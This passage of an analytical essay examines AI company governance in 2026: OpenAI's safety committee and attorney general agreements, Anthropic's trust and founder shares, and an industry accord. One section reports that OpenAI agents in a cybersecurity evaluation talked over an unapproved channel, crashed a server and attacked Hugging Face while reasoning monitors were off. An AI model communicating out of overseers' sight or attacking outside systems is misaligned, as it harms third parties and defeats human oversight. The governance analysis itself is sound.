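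Under the agreement, the California Attorney General must receive the contract that gives the SSC its approval right. Senior people from the PBC must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year. The Foundation must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the PBC, a change to its mission, a cut in the rights of the Class N shares, or a move of either organization's headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to examine such a change at the Foundation's expense. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

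None of these rights covers model releases, and OpenAI does not have to notify either attorney general before one. California can charge the Foundation for experts only for the corporate changes on the list, and a quarterly meeting might fall ten weeks after a release. The attorneys general can insist that the committee exists, has its powers and has a chair who is not on the PBC's board, but the agreements do not let them decide whether a model is safe enough.

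The commitment that comes closest to addressing the substance of safety decisions is a rule in the PBC's charter. On safety and security issues, directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest." This rule goes well beyond the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation's directors.

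Proving a breach would be difficult, because a court would ask what the directors considered, not whether they were right. If the minutes recorded a director objecting that a delay would cost $500 million in sales, an attorney general would have good evidence. But the director could argue for the same release date by saying that a delay would let a less careful rival get ahead, which is an argument about the mission. The rule also applies only to directors, while the Preparedness Framework leaves the first decision to the chief executive. Altman is a director too, but the framework lets him delegate the decision to someone who may not be one.

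OpenAI neither appoints nor pays the attorneys general, who are both elected by voters. But their states benefit from the company's success. The California memorandum opens by mentioning the thousands of jobs and the tax revenue that OpenAI brings, and its first commitment is to keep the headquarters in the state. Delaware gets a large part of its budget from companies that incorporate there. An attorney general who pressed OpenAI so hard that it left would have to explain its departure to voters, though this doesn't show that either official was lenient.

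### Two delays

The best evidence that the SSC uses its power comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and AI policy advocates who had opposed the restructuring, quotes Kolter's testimony from May 2026. He said that on two occasions "we sort of formally requested a delay." On many others, he said, the committee had asked for more data before its final review, which had delayed the model. He added that nobody had pushed back.

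This sworn testimony shows that the committee affected release dates. Its indirect influence may matter more than the two formal requests, since a team that expects hard questions has a reason to do more tests beforehand. But Kolter was describing his own committee's work, and the published extracts do not identify the models, the reasons or the length of the delays. The lack of resistance could mean that management respects the committee, or equally that the committee has never asked for anything management badly wanted to refuse. "Requested" is also an odd word for the chair to use, since the committee had the right to withhold its approval.

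### The Hugging Face breach as a series of decisions

Two months after the testimony, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain pieced together the company's decisions from its technical report, a conference talk and news coverage:

- From May 12, AI agents that OpenAI intended to keep apart were exchanging messages through a channel it had not approved. A team noticed that month but did not see the significance.
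- On June 27, staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation. They advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required."
- On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and wiped the agents' channel as a side effect.
- On July 7, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations.
- Over the following weekend, about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which involved more than 17,000 separate actions.
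- On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which it also reported to the police. Only then did OpenAI realise that its own models were responsible, about a week after the event.
- On July 21, OpenAI told the public.

OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning were not running on these evaluations. Not For Private Gain argues that the company could have foreseen and avoided the attack. Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were, and the campaign notes that models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems. The June 27 advice is still hard to defend, because the staff who gave it already knew which evaluation was causing the problem.

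Different advice on June 27, or a decision not to restart the test on July 7, could have stopped the attack. Nothing public shows that the SSC took part in either decision or knew about the earlier failures. Read literally, its approval right covers both, since letting a dangerous test continue is an action relating to safety and security. But restarting an internal test doesn't naturally trigger a review the way a product launch does, because a company's leaders are bound to notice a launch. If the staff running the test think the problem is minor, they have no reason to refer the decision upwards, and the committee can't use its approval right on a decision it doesn't know about.

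The Foundation's board, the PBC's board and the attorneys general would also have heard about the agents, if at all, from a company that did not yet understand what had happened. Another committee above the SSC would not have helped, because this was a common-cause failure in which every reviewer depended on the same source.

Afterwards, OpenAI gave the SSC oversight of its investigation. This was a sensible use of the committee but slightly awkward, since the investigation should cover what the committee knew. METR, an outside evaluator, also investigated.

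### Who cleared Astra and who held back its successor

If the approval right works as the memorandum describes, the SSC must have agreed to Astra's release. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site relaying the American outlet TechCrunch, reported that the committee has the final say on such releases. It also reported that Kolter, the committee's chair, had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, and that OpenAI had not answered TechCrunch's question about his views. Kolter had therefore not publicly explained why the breach did not count against the release, or what had changed since.

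The committee also had no written standard to apply to a Critical model. Not For Private Gain criticizes the company for improvising Astra's safeguards "at the moment of need." They included isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access, more monitoring and stronger protection for the model's weights. OpenAI had slowed some training while it put them in place. The safeguards may be good, and the committee could have halted the release if it thought otherwise, since its power to do so does not depend on the framework.

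OpenAI decided to delay GPT-6.1 Astra, but it is unclear who made the decision. Management is more likely than the committee, because the company's head of safety systems, who works for management, gave the public explanation that the model fell short of the bar. But Kolter's testimony suggests that the committee often delays models by asking questions, and such a delay would look like management's choice from outside.

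The company has also given up some advantage to be careful. In a November essay, it said that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. This is OpenAI's own account, and its leaders published it while asking for shared standards that would bind their rivals too. Still, if management never accepted such disadvantages, it would probably have released GPT-6.1 Astra on schedule. To know how much the SSC adds, an outsider would need to see a case where management wanted to go ahead and the committee refused, and no such case is public.

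### Nine directors on both boards

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, all except Kolter and Paul Christiano, also sit on the PBC's board. This overlap is the objection critics press hardest. If the Foundation's board votes by simple majority, removing a PBC director takes six votes, so Kolter and Christiano would need four more, all from people who sit on the PBC's board themselves. Removing the PBC's whole board would require at least four directors to vote for their own removal.

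OpenAI says the overlap keeps the mission and commercial success together and avoids "fragmented governance." The argument has some force after 2023, when a board with little connection to the investors made a decision it could not carry through. Directors on both boards should also be better informed than outsiders. But the overlap means that the Foundation's board mostly reviews decisions that its own members made, or could have stopped, as directors of the PBC. The California Attorney General's memorandum requires these directors to have annual training on their duties to each board. The chief compliance officer of the PBC, the company under review, helps deliver that training.

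Some directors have other ties to the business. OpenAI Foundation announced in July that David Vélez, founder of the bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of the bank BNY, were joining both boards. Not For Private Gain points out that both run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card*, an unsigned campaign page, states that D'Angelo, who sits on the SSC, held shares in the chip company Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it. The memorandum requires most of the PBC's directors to be independent, but lets the PBC's board decide whether an outside interest compromises a director's judgement.

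The Foundation itself owns shares that Not For Private Gain values at close to $200 billion. If delaying a model took 1 percent off the company's value, the Foundation would lose about $2 billion, twice the minimum it planned to spend on charitable work in a year. The mission-only rule forbids directors from considering that loss in a safety decision, but they will know about it.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

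Not For Private Gain published its report in early September. On September 9, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano would join its board and the SSC. He would be only a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. Until 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also helped invent a standard method of training language models from human feedback. He advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models, and said he would recuse himself there from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations.

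His appointment answers the criticism of the SSC's expertise better than the criticism of its independence. Few people are better able to question the company's technical claims. Christiano used to work for OpenAI, but when he joined the board he wrote publicly that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level (*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, 2026). In the same statement, he said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that people should judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results." He was probably right to claim so little for his own role as a new member of the final reviewer.

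Christiano's appointment met Delaware's requirement for a second independent director, but apparently not California's. The Delaware Department of Justice required that by late October 2026 at least two of the Foundation's directors, including Kolter, should not sit on the PBC's board, and the appointment satisfied that about six weeks early. The California memorandum requires "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director," besides Kolter, to serve only on the Foundation's board. "Current" most naturally means a director at the time of the agreement, and Christiano was not one. OpenAI had also promised, in describing its structure, that an existing director would "transition" to the Foundation's board alone.

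The wording matters because moving an existing director would have cut the number on both boards by one, while adding a new one only lowers their proportion. Even so, *OpenAI Report Card*, which is hostile to the company, accepts that the appointment met the minimum requirement, and California's attorney general might have preferred a specialist anyway.

### Staff, scope and an out-of-date framework

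The SSC's members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the PBC, though it had hired people to run its grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety," and called the nonprofit a grantmaking organisation. That is a strange description of a body that can halt a release, though it carries less weight because he was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research.

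The PBC must provide the Foundation with the staff, technology and services it reasonably needs, free of charge. Under the California memorandum, the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree, so management cannot lawfully withhold staff from the SSC against the Foundation's wishes. If the SSC has no analysts of its own, the Foundation's board probably has not asked for any. Hiring a few engineers who could run their own tests would cost little and would help the SSC more than adding another director.

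Nobody outside OpenAI and a few government offices knows exactly what the SSC may approve. The phrase "safety and security" might cover only releases, or it might also cover a restarted evaluation or a contract with the Pentagon. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish the contract and the resolution of September 2024. The request seems reasonable, because outsiders need to know how far a committee's authority extends to tell whether it has failed to use it.

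The campaign's complaint about the Preparedness Framework is also well founded. OpenAI had promised to review the document at least once a year. Seventeen months after its last revision, the framework still did not mention that OpenAI now consists of a nonprofit and a PBC, or describe the SSC's power to require safeguards.

In May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which Not For Private Gain calls a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to working with outside testers, but in the newer document it says only that it "may" seek outside input. The newer framework also applies mainly to models used outside the company, so it would not cover most of the decisions behind the Hugging Face breach. California can fine OpenAI for breaking the newer framework under a state law, SB 53, so the weaker promises are easier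 to enforce than the stronger ones. "Watered-down" is not quite fair, because the newer framework covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from the older one.

OpenAI's November description of its safeguards covers research and internal use, where the summer's failures occurred. But even a good revision of the Preparedness Framework would come too late to affect Astra's clearance.

### The missing report and the planned share sale

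The PBC must also publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. The first was due around the end of October 2026, but OpenAI did not appear to have published it by the end of November. Not For Private Gain had asked for the report to disclose when the SSC had delayed a model, what the committee had learned about incidents and when, and how many staff the committee had. The California Attorney General's memorandum does not require any of this, so a report that described only useful products and generous grants might well comply.

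OpenAI also plans to sell shares to the public. It filed paperwork in June and now expects to list in 2027, according to Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*. The Foundation keeps control for as long as it holds its Class N shares, but the memorandum lets the Foundation's own board decide whether to give them up. California's attorney general would get 21 days' notice of a change of control and could use that time to go to court, but the memorandum gives him no veto. If new investors objected to the SSC, the directors who sit on both boards would decide whether to resist or agree.

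A listing would also let more stockholders sue to enforce the public purpose. While OpenAI is unlisted, they need 2 percent of its shares, which would be worth $25 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation that Mint reports for its latest funding round. If it were listed, Delaware law would also accept shares worth $2 million, so a wealthy person worried about safety could buy enough to sue. Courts would probably still defer to the directors' judgement.

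### California goes to court

The Hugging Face breach was an early test of the attorneys general's role. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI for information on October 1, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The subpoena may mean that his office was not learning enough from the regular meetings, although an office preparing a lawsuit would probably have issued one anyway.

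Some campaigners had wanted him to act sooner and more broadly. In May a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups asked him to revisit the whole agreement in light of evidence from the Musk trial, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The terms make that difficult. He agreed not to object to the restructuring on condition that OpenAI's information was accurate and complete, so he would probably have to show that the information was inaccurate or incomplete, or that OpenAI had broken a commitment.

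On November 16, California's attorney general sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, alleging that it had failed to secure and monitor the testing of its models, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He counted the hack as one of 80 known incidents and called it the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had found, and that the company had worked constructively with his office. The same day, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four outside groups that would assess its models from inside the company.

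The claims CBS News describes are for public nuisance, meaning unreasonable interference with the public's rights, and for breaking California's Unfair Competition Law. Neither depends on the memorandum or on OpenAI's charitable status, so an attorney general could bring them against any AI developer. They also bring a court closer to the substance of a safety decision than the mission-only rule does, because a judge deciding whether OpenAI's testing endangered the public has to consider how good the safeguards were, whatever the directors had in mind.

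The penalties are unlikely to worry OpenAI. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 17,000 actions against Hugging Face separately, the maximum would be about $43 million, less than 0.01 percent of OpenAI's value. An order to change how it tests models would matter much more. But the suit came almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the breach, and by then Astra had been on the market for ten weeks.

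## Anthropic: a trust, seven founders and the power to overrule

At OpenAI, the checks above management belong to a nonprofit's directors and two public officials. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, relies on a private trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, and the board can dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. But the company's seven founders control most other stockholder votes, and enough stockholders acting together can change the trust without the trustees' consent.

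Much of this became public only when Anthropic prepared to sell shares. On October 26, it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the disclosure document American law requires before a public offering. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), so the terms in the filing now apply to a listed company.

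### Who decides on a release

Anthropic's safety framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. From October 2024 until February 2026, the policy gave the final decision on a release to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who makes sure the company carries out the policy. Jared Kaplan, another founder, took that post in 2024. Before going ahead with a release, the two had to share their decision with the board and the LTBT, along with the evidence on the model's capabilities and any feedback they had received, but they did not need either body's agreement.

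Executives and staff still decide how to train and release Claude, and the board supervises them, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The S-1 explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They can remove directors but cannot block a release.

The trustees may have better access to evidence than most outside reviewers. According to *The Filing*, a 2026 blog post, the LTBT receives regular safety briefings, can ask for an external review of Anthropic's risk reports, and approves the choice of reviewers. Risk reports are the company's own assessments of the dangers its models pose. If the post is right, an external review could help the trustees more than several extra briefings, because it could reveal mistakes that the briefings repeat. But a reviewer who sees only the report can find a bad argument and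 still miss a test result the company left out. Anthropic has separately pledged to give outside evaluators continuing access inside the company.

### The pledge to pause

The policy's best-known promise dated from its first version, in 2023. If Anthropic's models became dangerous faster than the company could build the required safeguards, it would pause training or delay release until it caught up, regardless of what other companies did. Version 3.0, effective February 24, 2026, made this promise conditional. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

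A serious argument for this change is that if one careful company stops and its rivals carry on, the most capable models will come from the rivals, and the careful company will have less money for safety research. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, found a similar position in the S-1. He concluded that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. Making a weaker promise that the company can keep may also be better than breaking a stronger one.

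Anthropic itself judges whether it has a significant lead. In a close race it usually won't have one, and an outsider checking compliance would have little to examine.

Under the version of the policy then in force, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would propose a change, and the board would approve it "in consultation with" the LTBT. The trustees could object to a change, but only the directors could reject it. Amodei could therefore propose the change as chief executive and vote for it as a director.

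The trust did not yet have a majority on the board either. Four of the seven seats belong to the trust, but Vas Narasimhan, the head of drugmaker Novartis, joined only in April 2026. In February, the trust's appointees held at most three of six seats. Three directors could have prevented a majority for the change, unless a tie-breaking rule applied, but there is no public sign that they tried. The trustees may well have agreed with the new version.

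On the day of the listing, Amodei said Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). This goes further than the current policy, but Amodei is the person whose decisions need review, and he can withdraw the statement without asking anyone.

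### The trust Anthropic designed in 2023

Anthropic announced the LTBT in 2023 as a response to a problem in company law. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over the harm it causes them, but the general public cannot. Only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, but that did not make its directors answerable to the public. It therefore designed the LTBT to be a stockholder that would represent the public's interests.

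Anthropic gave the trust a special class of stock, Class T, with the right to elect and remove some of the directors. This right grew in stages as time passed and the company raised money, and Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* says that an earlier version of the charter tied one stage to $6 billion in total funds raised. Anthropic said it phased in the right because a young company often works best with few people to consult, but needs more checks as it matures and affects more outsiders.

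Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. One was Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so they are better protected from management than the members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, who depend on management for reappointment. But a group that chooses its own members can drift in any direction without an outsider having a vote.

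The trust's legal form makes it even harder for outsiders to correct the trustees. Most private trusts have beneficiaries, who can sue trustees for neglecting their interests. The LTBT is a purpose trust, which has a goal instead of beneficiaries. Its goal, which it shares with the company, is to see advanced AI built and looked after responsibly, so that humanity is better off in the long run. Delaware law allows the document that creates such a trust to name someone who can enforce it, and a court can appoint an enforcer if the document names nobody.

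John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, three of the lawyers who helped design the LTBT, explained in 2023 that the company can enforce the trust, as can groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. Unlike an attorney general supervising a charity, who can take the public's side, Anthropic and its investors would have little reason to complain if the trustees were too lenient with the company. They would have a much better reason to sue trustees who were too strict.

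The trust also has a right to advance notice of some actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a study of the company's charter shortly before the listing, gives two examples, a transfer of a sufficiently capable model and a transfer of a majority of the shares. Early notice matters because the trust can act only through directors, who need time to meet and vote. The notice provisions do not seem intended to cover ordinary product releases.

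### What the founders gained before the listing

In September 2026, Anthropic was asking its stockholders to approve a special share for its founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the S-1 sets out five classes of stock, only one of which the public can buy.

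| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of the profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and employees | One per share on general matters | Yes |
| F | The founders' company, Founder LLC, which has the only share | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| T | The LTBT, which has the only share | Elects and removes the Class T directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A narrow set of special matters | No |
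| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

Issuing more Class A shares does not reduce the founders' 50.1 percent. The seven founders decide by majority how to use the Class F share, with one vote each, so any four can direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If there is no majority, the share's votes are generally split in the same proportions as the Class A stockholders' votes, according to Popular AI. The seven are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah.

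The founders also have ordinary shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million for each of them, including some stock options. At the offer price of $83, each founder's holding is worth about $20 billion, and together the holdings are worth about $141 billion, roughly an eighth of the company's value. The public bought about 7 percent in the offering. According to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026), Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities. The founders' actual voting power on general matters is therefore several percentage points above 50.1 percent, and Anthropic warns public investors in the S-1 that they cannot change the result "regardless of how they vote."

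Investors without votes can still apply pressure through contracts. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, so a long delay to an important model could cost Anthropic money it expected. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's purchases and leases due within 12 months at $69.8 billion, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. But Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before it received the proceeds of the offering. It could afford to hold back a model for a few weeks, even if the delay made management unpopular with the company's partners.

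### The fourth seat and the nominating committee

The trust has the right to elect four of seven directors, a majority, but Mowshowitz cautions that one of the four seats is "trickier" than the others. The trust reportedly nominates a candidate for that seat, but the choice is also subject to a nominating committee on which the founders have influence. The trust fills its other three seats without this complication, and the founders' votes normally decide the remaining three. If the committee can refuse the trust's candidate, the trust is certain of only three seats, one short of a majority.

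Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to control nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company," in which one holder elects most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust, and it uses the exemption only for its nominating and governance committee, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Daniela Amodei, a founder, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, can therefore sit on that committee (The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*), which gives her a formal role in choosing directors.

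Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust appears to have appointed both. They are more independent of management than Anthropic's own safety staff, but neither is an AI researcher, whereas OpenAI's committee has two AI researchers, Zico Kolter and Christiano. Narasimhan's experience of drug regulation may be useful, since drug companies have to show that a product is safe before selling it. But a committee of two would have trouble testing management's claims about a model without technical staff of its own.

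### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic expected to make most changes to the trust by agreement between the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders. In 2023 it also included what it called "failsafe" provisions, which allow changes to the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent if "sufficiently large supermajorities" of stockholders agree. The announcement gave no percentages but said the required supermajorities would rise as the trust gained power.

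Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The employees' votes come from Class E shares, which he describes as almost entirely proportional to the shares that employees have pledged to charity. International Business Times and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* both describe all five share classes but don't mention an override, so readers of either would probably think the trust is more secure than it is.

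Before the listing, loops found nothing in the company's charter that let other stockholders overrule the trust. Converting the trust's Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several classes. From this, loops inferred that the means of dismantling the trust had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public at that point. The location of the override matters in a dispute because, under Delaware law, a board has to approve a charter amendment before stockholders vote on it, so directors loyal to the trust could refuse. If the override is in the trust agreement, stockholders may be able to use it without the board.

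The strength of this power depends on the percentage required. Suppose, for illustration, that the Class F share carried its usual 50.1 percent of the votes in the supermajority count. At a threshold of 75 percent, the founders would need about half of all the other votes. They would need 70 percent at a threshold of 85 percent, and 80 percent at a threshold of 90 percent. Their ordinary shares would provide some of these votes. The actual count could be very different, because Class E shares exist to vote on special matters like this one. Still, when one group starts with half the votes, knowing only that a supermajority is required is not enough to judge how safe the trust is.

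### A release the trustees want to stop

Suppose the trustees learn that Anthropic will release a new model in two weeks. They think its safeguards are too weak, but Amodei disagrees.

The trustees would probably start by talking to Amodei and the directors they elected. They could also ask for an external review, but a serious one might take longer than two weeks, and the company could release the model before the review ended. NDTV Profit notes that the trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly, so if persuasion fails, it has to act through the board.

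If all four Class T directors agree with the trustees, they can outvote the other three and order management to wait. This could happen within a week, but they would need a meeting, because Delaware law lets directors act in writing only if all of them sign. Daniela Amodei chairs the board, so the bylaws on who can call a meeting could matter a great deal, and directors preparing for such a dispute would check them beforehand.

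But the four directors may not agree. The trustees cannot tell them how to vote, since every director has a legal duty to use their own judgement on the company's behalf, but the trustees can remove a director who disagrees with them. The LTBT has the only Class T share, so removal might take a day if Anthropic's rules let it act in writing, or several weeks if they require a formal meeting.

Finding a replacement is likely to take much longer. Jay Kreps left one of the trust's seats in May 2026, and loops reported that it was still vacant on October 7. During the vacancy, the trust's appointees held three of the six votes, and the charter let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If that rule still applies, trustees who removed a reluctant director without a successor ready would leave the decision to Amodei. They would need a candidate who had already agreed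 to serve and understood the company well enough to vote on a release within days.

A halt might take less than a week if the existing directors support it, two or three weeks if the trustees have replacements waiting, and several months if they have to start looking for them. Only the first of these is sure to come before the launch. A later halt could still limit the harm if Anthropic withdrew the model. About 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so those companies would also have to stop offering the model.

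If the board ordered a halt and Amodei refused, the directors could dismiss him, but they would face most of the risks that defeated OpenAI's board in November 2023. He would also keep much of his power, because he would remain a director until the stockholders voted him out, and the founders' Class F share accounts for most of that vote. That share lasts as long as at least three founders remain in Founder LLC.

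The founders could respond by asking employees to help them overrule the trust. Delaware law requires at least ten days' notice of a stockholder meeting, and a large listed company usually needs several weeks to organise one. The founders could move faster if written consent is enough. So even if the trustees won a halt in the first week, they might lose their powers in the second month.

Even then, the delay would have given other people time to act. A listed American company has to disclose a director's departure within four business days, so journalists and regulators would soon ask why the trust had removed one. Some of the founders or employees might also change their minds after hearing the trustees' reasons. Listing has made such a dispute harder to keep private, which is an improvement over the time when the trust could change the board of an unlisted company.

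### Is the trust powerless?

In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked the safety practices of AI companies, argued that Anthropic had shown no evidence that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Stockholders could apparently change or abolish the trust, and the company had not published the details. He also argued that trustees who expected to be overruled might never challenge stockholders, so the absence of an override would not show that the trust had power.

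Some of what has happened since 2024 counts against the strong version of his claim. The trust gained the right to elect a majority, and it has filled seats with people who have independent careers and no obvious need to please Amodei. The founders' new share leaves the choice of most Class T directors to the trust. But electing directors whom management is happy to work with is an easy test of the trust's independence, and the trust is not known to have stopped anything the founders wanted.

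Mowshowitz's criticism is partly about the people the trust chooses. He thinks the LTBT looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. Its choices support his view. Besides Narasimhan and Liddell, it elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. All three know how to run or supervise large organisations and would probably notice if a chief executive hid information from the board, but they may be less likely to notice a badly designed safety test. The trust could correct this with one appointment, as the OpenAI Foundation did with Christiano.

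The designers justify the override by arguing that the trustees could be wrong. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and argued that few people get something like this right at the first attempt. If the trustees became unreasonable or fell under the influence of a government or a rival, no voter could remove them and they would go on choosing their own successors, so somebody needs a way to correct them. Requiring a supermajority makes it difficult to use that power over an ordinary disagreement.

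This is a good reason to have a check on the trustees, but a weaker reason to give that check to the founders and their employees. The trustees' main job is to make sure that the board properly supervises Anthropic's leaders, who are the founders, and the employees work for them. If the trustees do their job well and the founders dislike it, the wrong people have the power to overrule the trustees.

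The founders and many employees have less personal interest in a rushed release than most owners would. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Each would still keep about $4 billion at the offer price. The unusual and rather clever idea of tying employees' votes to charitable pledges gives more influence to people who have given up part of their own gain. However, the charities also benefit from a higher share price, and an employee who has given away a fortune may still want to see their model released.

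Anthropic could keep the override and make it less dangerous by delaying its effect. If a vote to weaken the trust took effect only after six months, the founders could still remove bad trustees, but they could not use the vote to push through a particular release. Requiring both sides to publish their reasons would let employees and the public judge the dispute before the change became final. The drawback is that unreasonable trustees could do damage for six months before the vote took effect.

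### A circle with unequal guards

On paper, Anthropic's arrangement resembles Hurwicz's ring of guards. The trust elects directors, the directors supervise the founders who manage the company, and the founders can join with employees to overrule the trust. Everyone in the ring is subject to review, which contradicts the regress argument's assumption that review runs in only one direction.

But the powers are unequal. The trust can bring about a founder's dismissal, but it cannot cancel the founders' share. The founders and employees can apparently remove all of the trust's powers, which would leave only reviewers outside the company. Braithwaite held that a circle works only if no body can dominate the others. Anthropic meets that condition only if the supermajority is hard to reach in practice. Otherwise, the structure is a chain that ends with the founders and the employees whose support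 they need.

That makes the employees more important than their narrow voting rights suggest. OpenAI's employees made its board back down in 2023 without having a formal vote. Anthropic's employees, about 5,300 people according to Mowshowitz, do have a vote on special matters, and could restrain the founders by refusing to vote with them. They know much more about the models than public investors do. But they would have to choose between the trustees, whom most of them have probably never met, and the people they work for.

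The founders may also disagree among themselves. If four of the seven sided with the trustees, Amodei could not use the Class F share against them. The founders left OpenAI together in 2020 and have worked closely since, so a split seems unlikely over an ordinary release, but it is more likely over one that several of them consider dangerous.

Stockholders can also sue over Anthropic's public purpose, and the listing has made this easier. They now need only $2 million of shares, about 24,000 at the offer price, instead of 2 percent of the company, which would cost about $22 billion. But Anthropic warns investors in its S-1 that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission, so a stockholder who sued over a cautious decision would have trouble claiming surprise.

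The founders' power can expire. If fewer than three of them remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the Class F and Class E shares disappear. The board then divides into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it slower for outsiders to replace the directors. Mowshowitz expects the LTBT to run Anthropic from then on, because the founders and employees would no longer have special shares to use against it. The trustees, who elect one another, would have most of the power that the founders have now. This would take at least 540 days after the number of founders in Founder LLC falls below three. Mowshowitz thinks the founders' share should last until well after the date when Anthropic anticipates the singularity, the point at which AI would transform the world.

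## The White House Accord: four layers that end in a board committee

OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust each grew out of one company's history. On September 29, 2026, six companies agreed to a simpler arrangement that almost any corporation could copy, in which review ends with an independent board committee. President Donald Trump signed their one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" here means AI, because Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to use that term instead of "AI," according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

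The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, the Grok developer now owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, and the chief executives signed for the rest. *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* (Hindustan Times) reports that the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended but did not sign. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites a source who said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had started thinking about the pact at a state dinner the week before.

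### The text

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord. Each company commits to four layers of "controls and audits":

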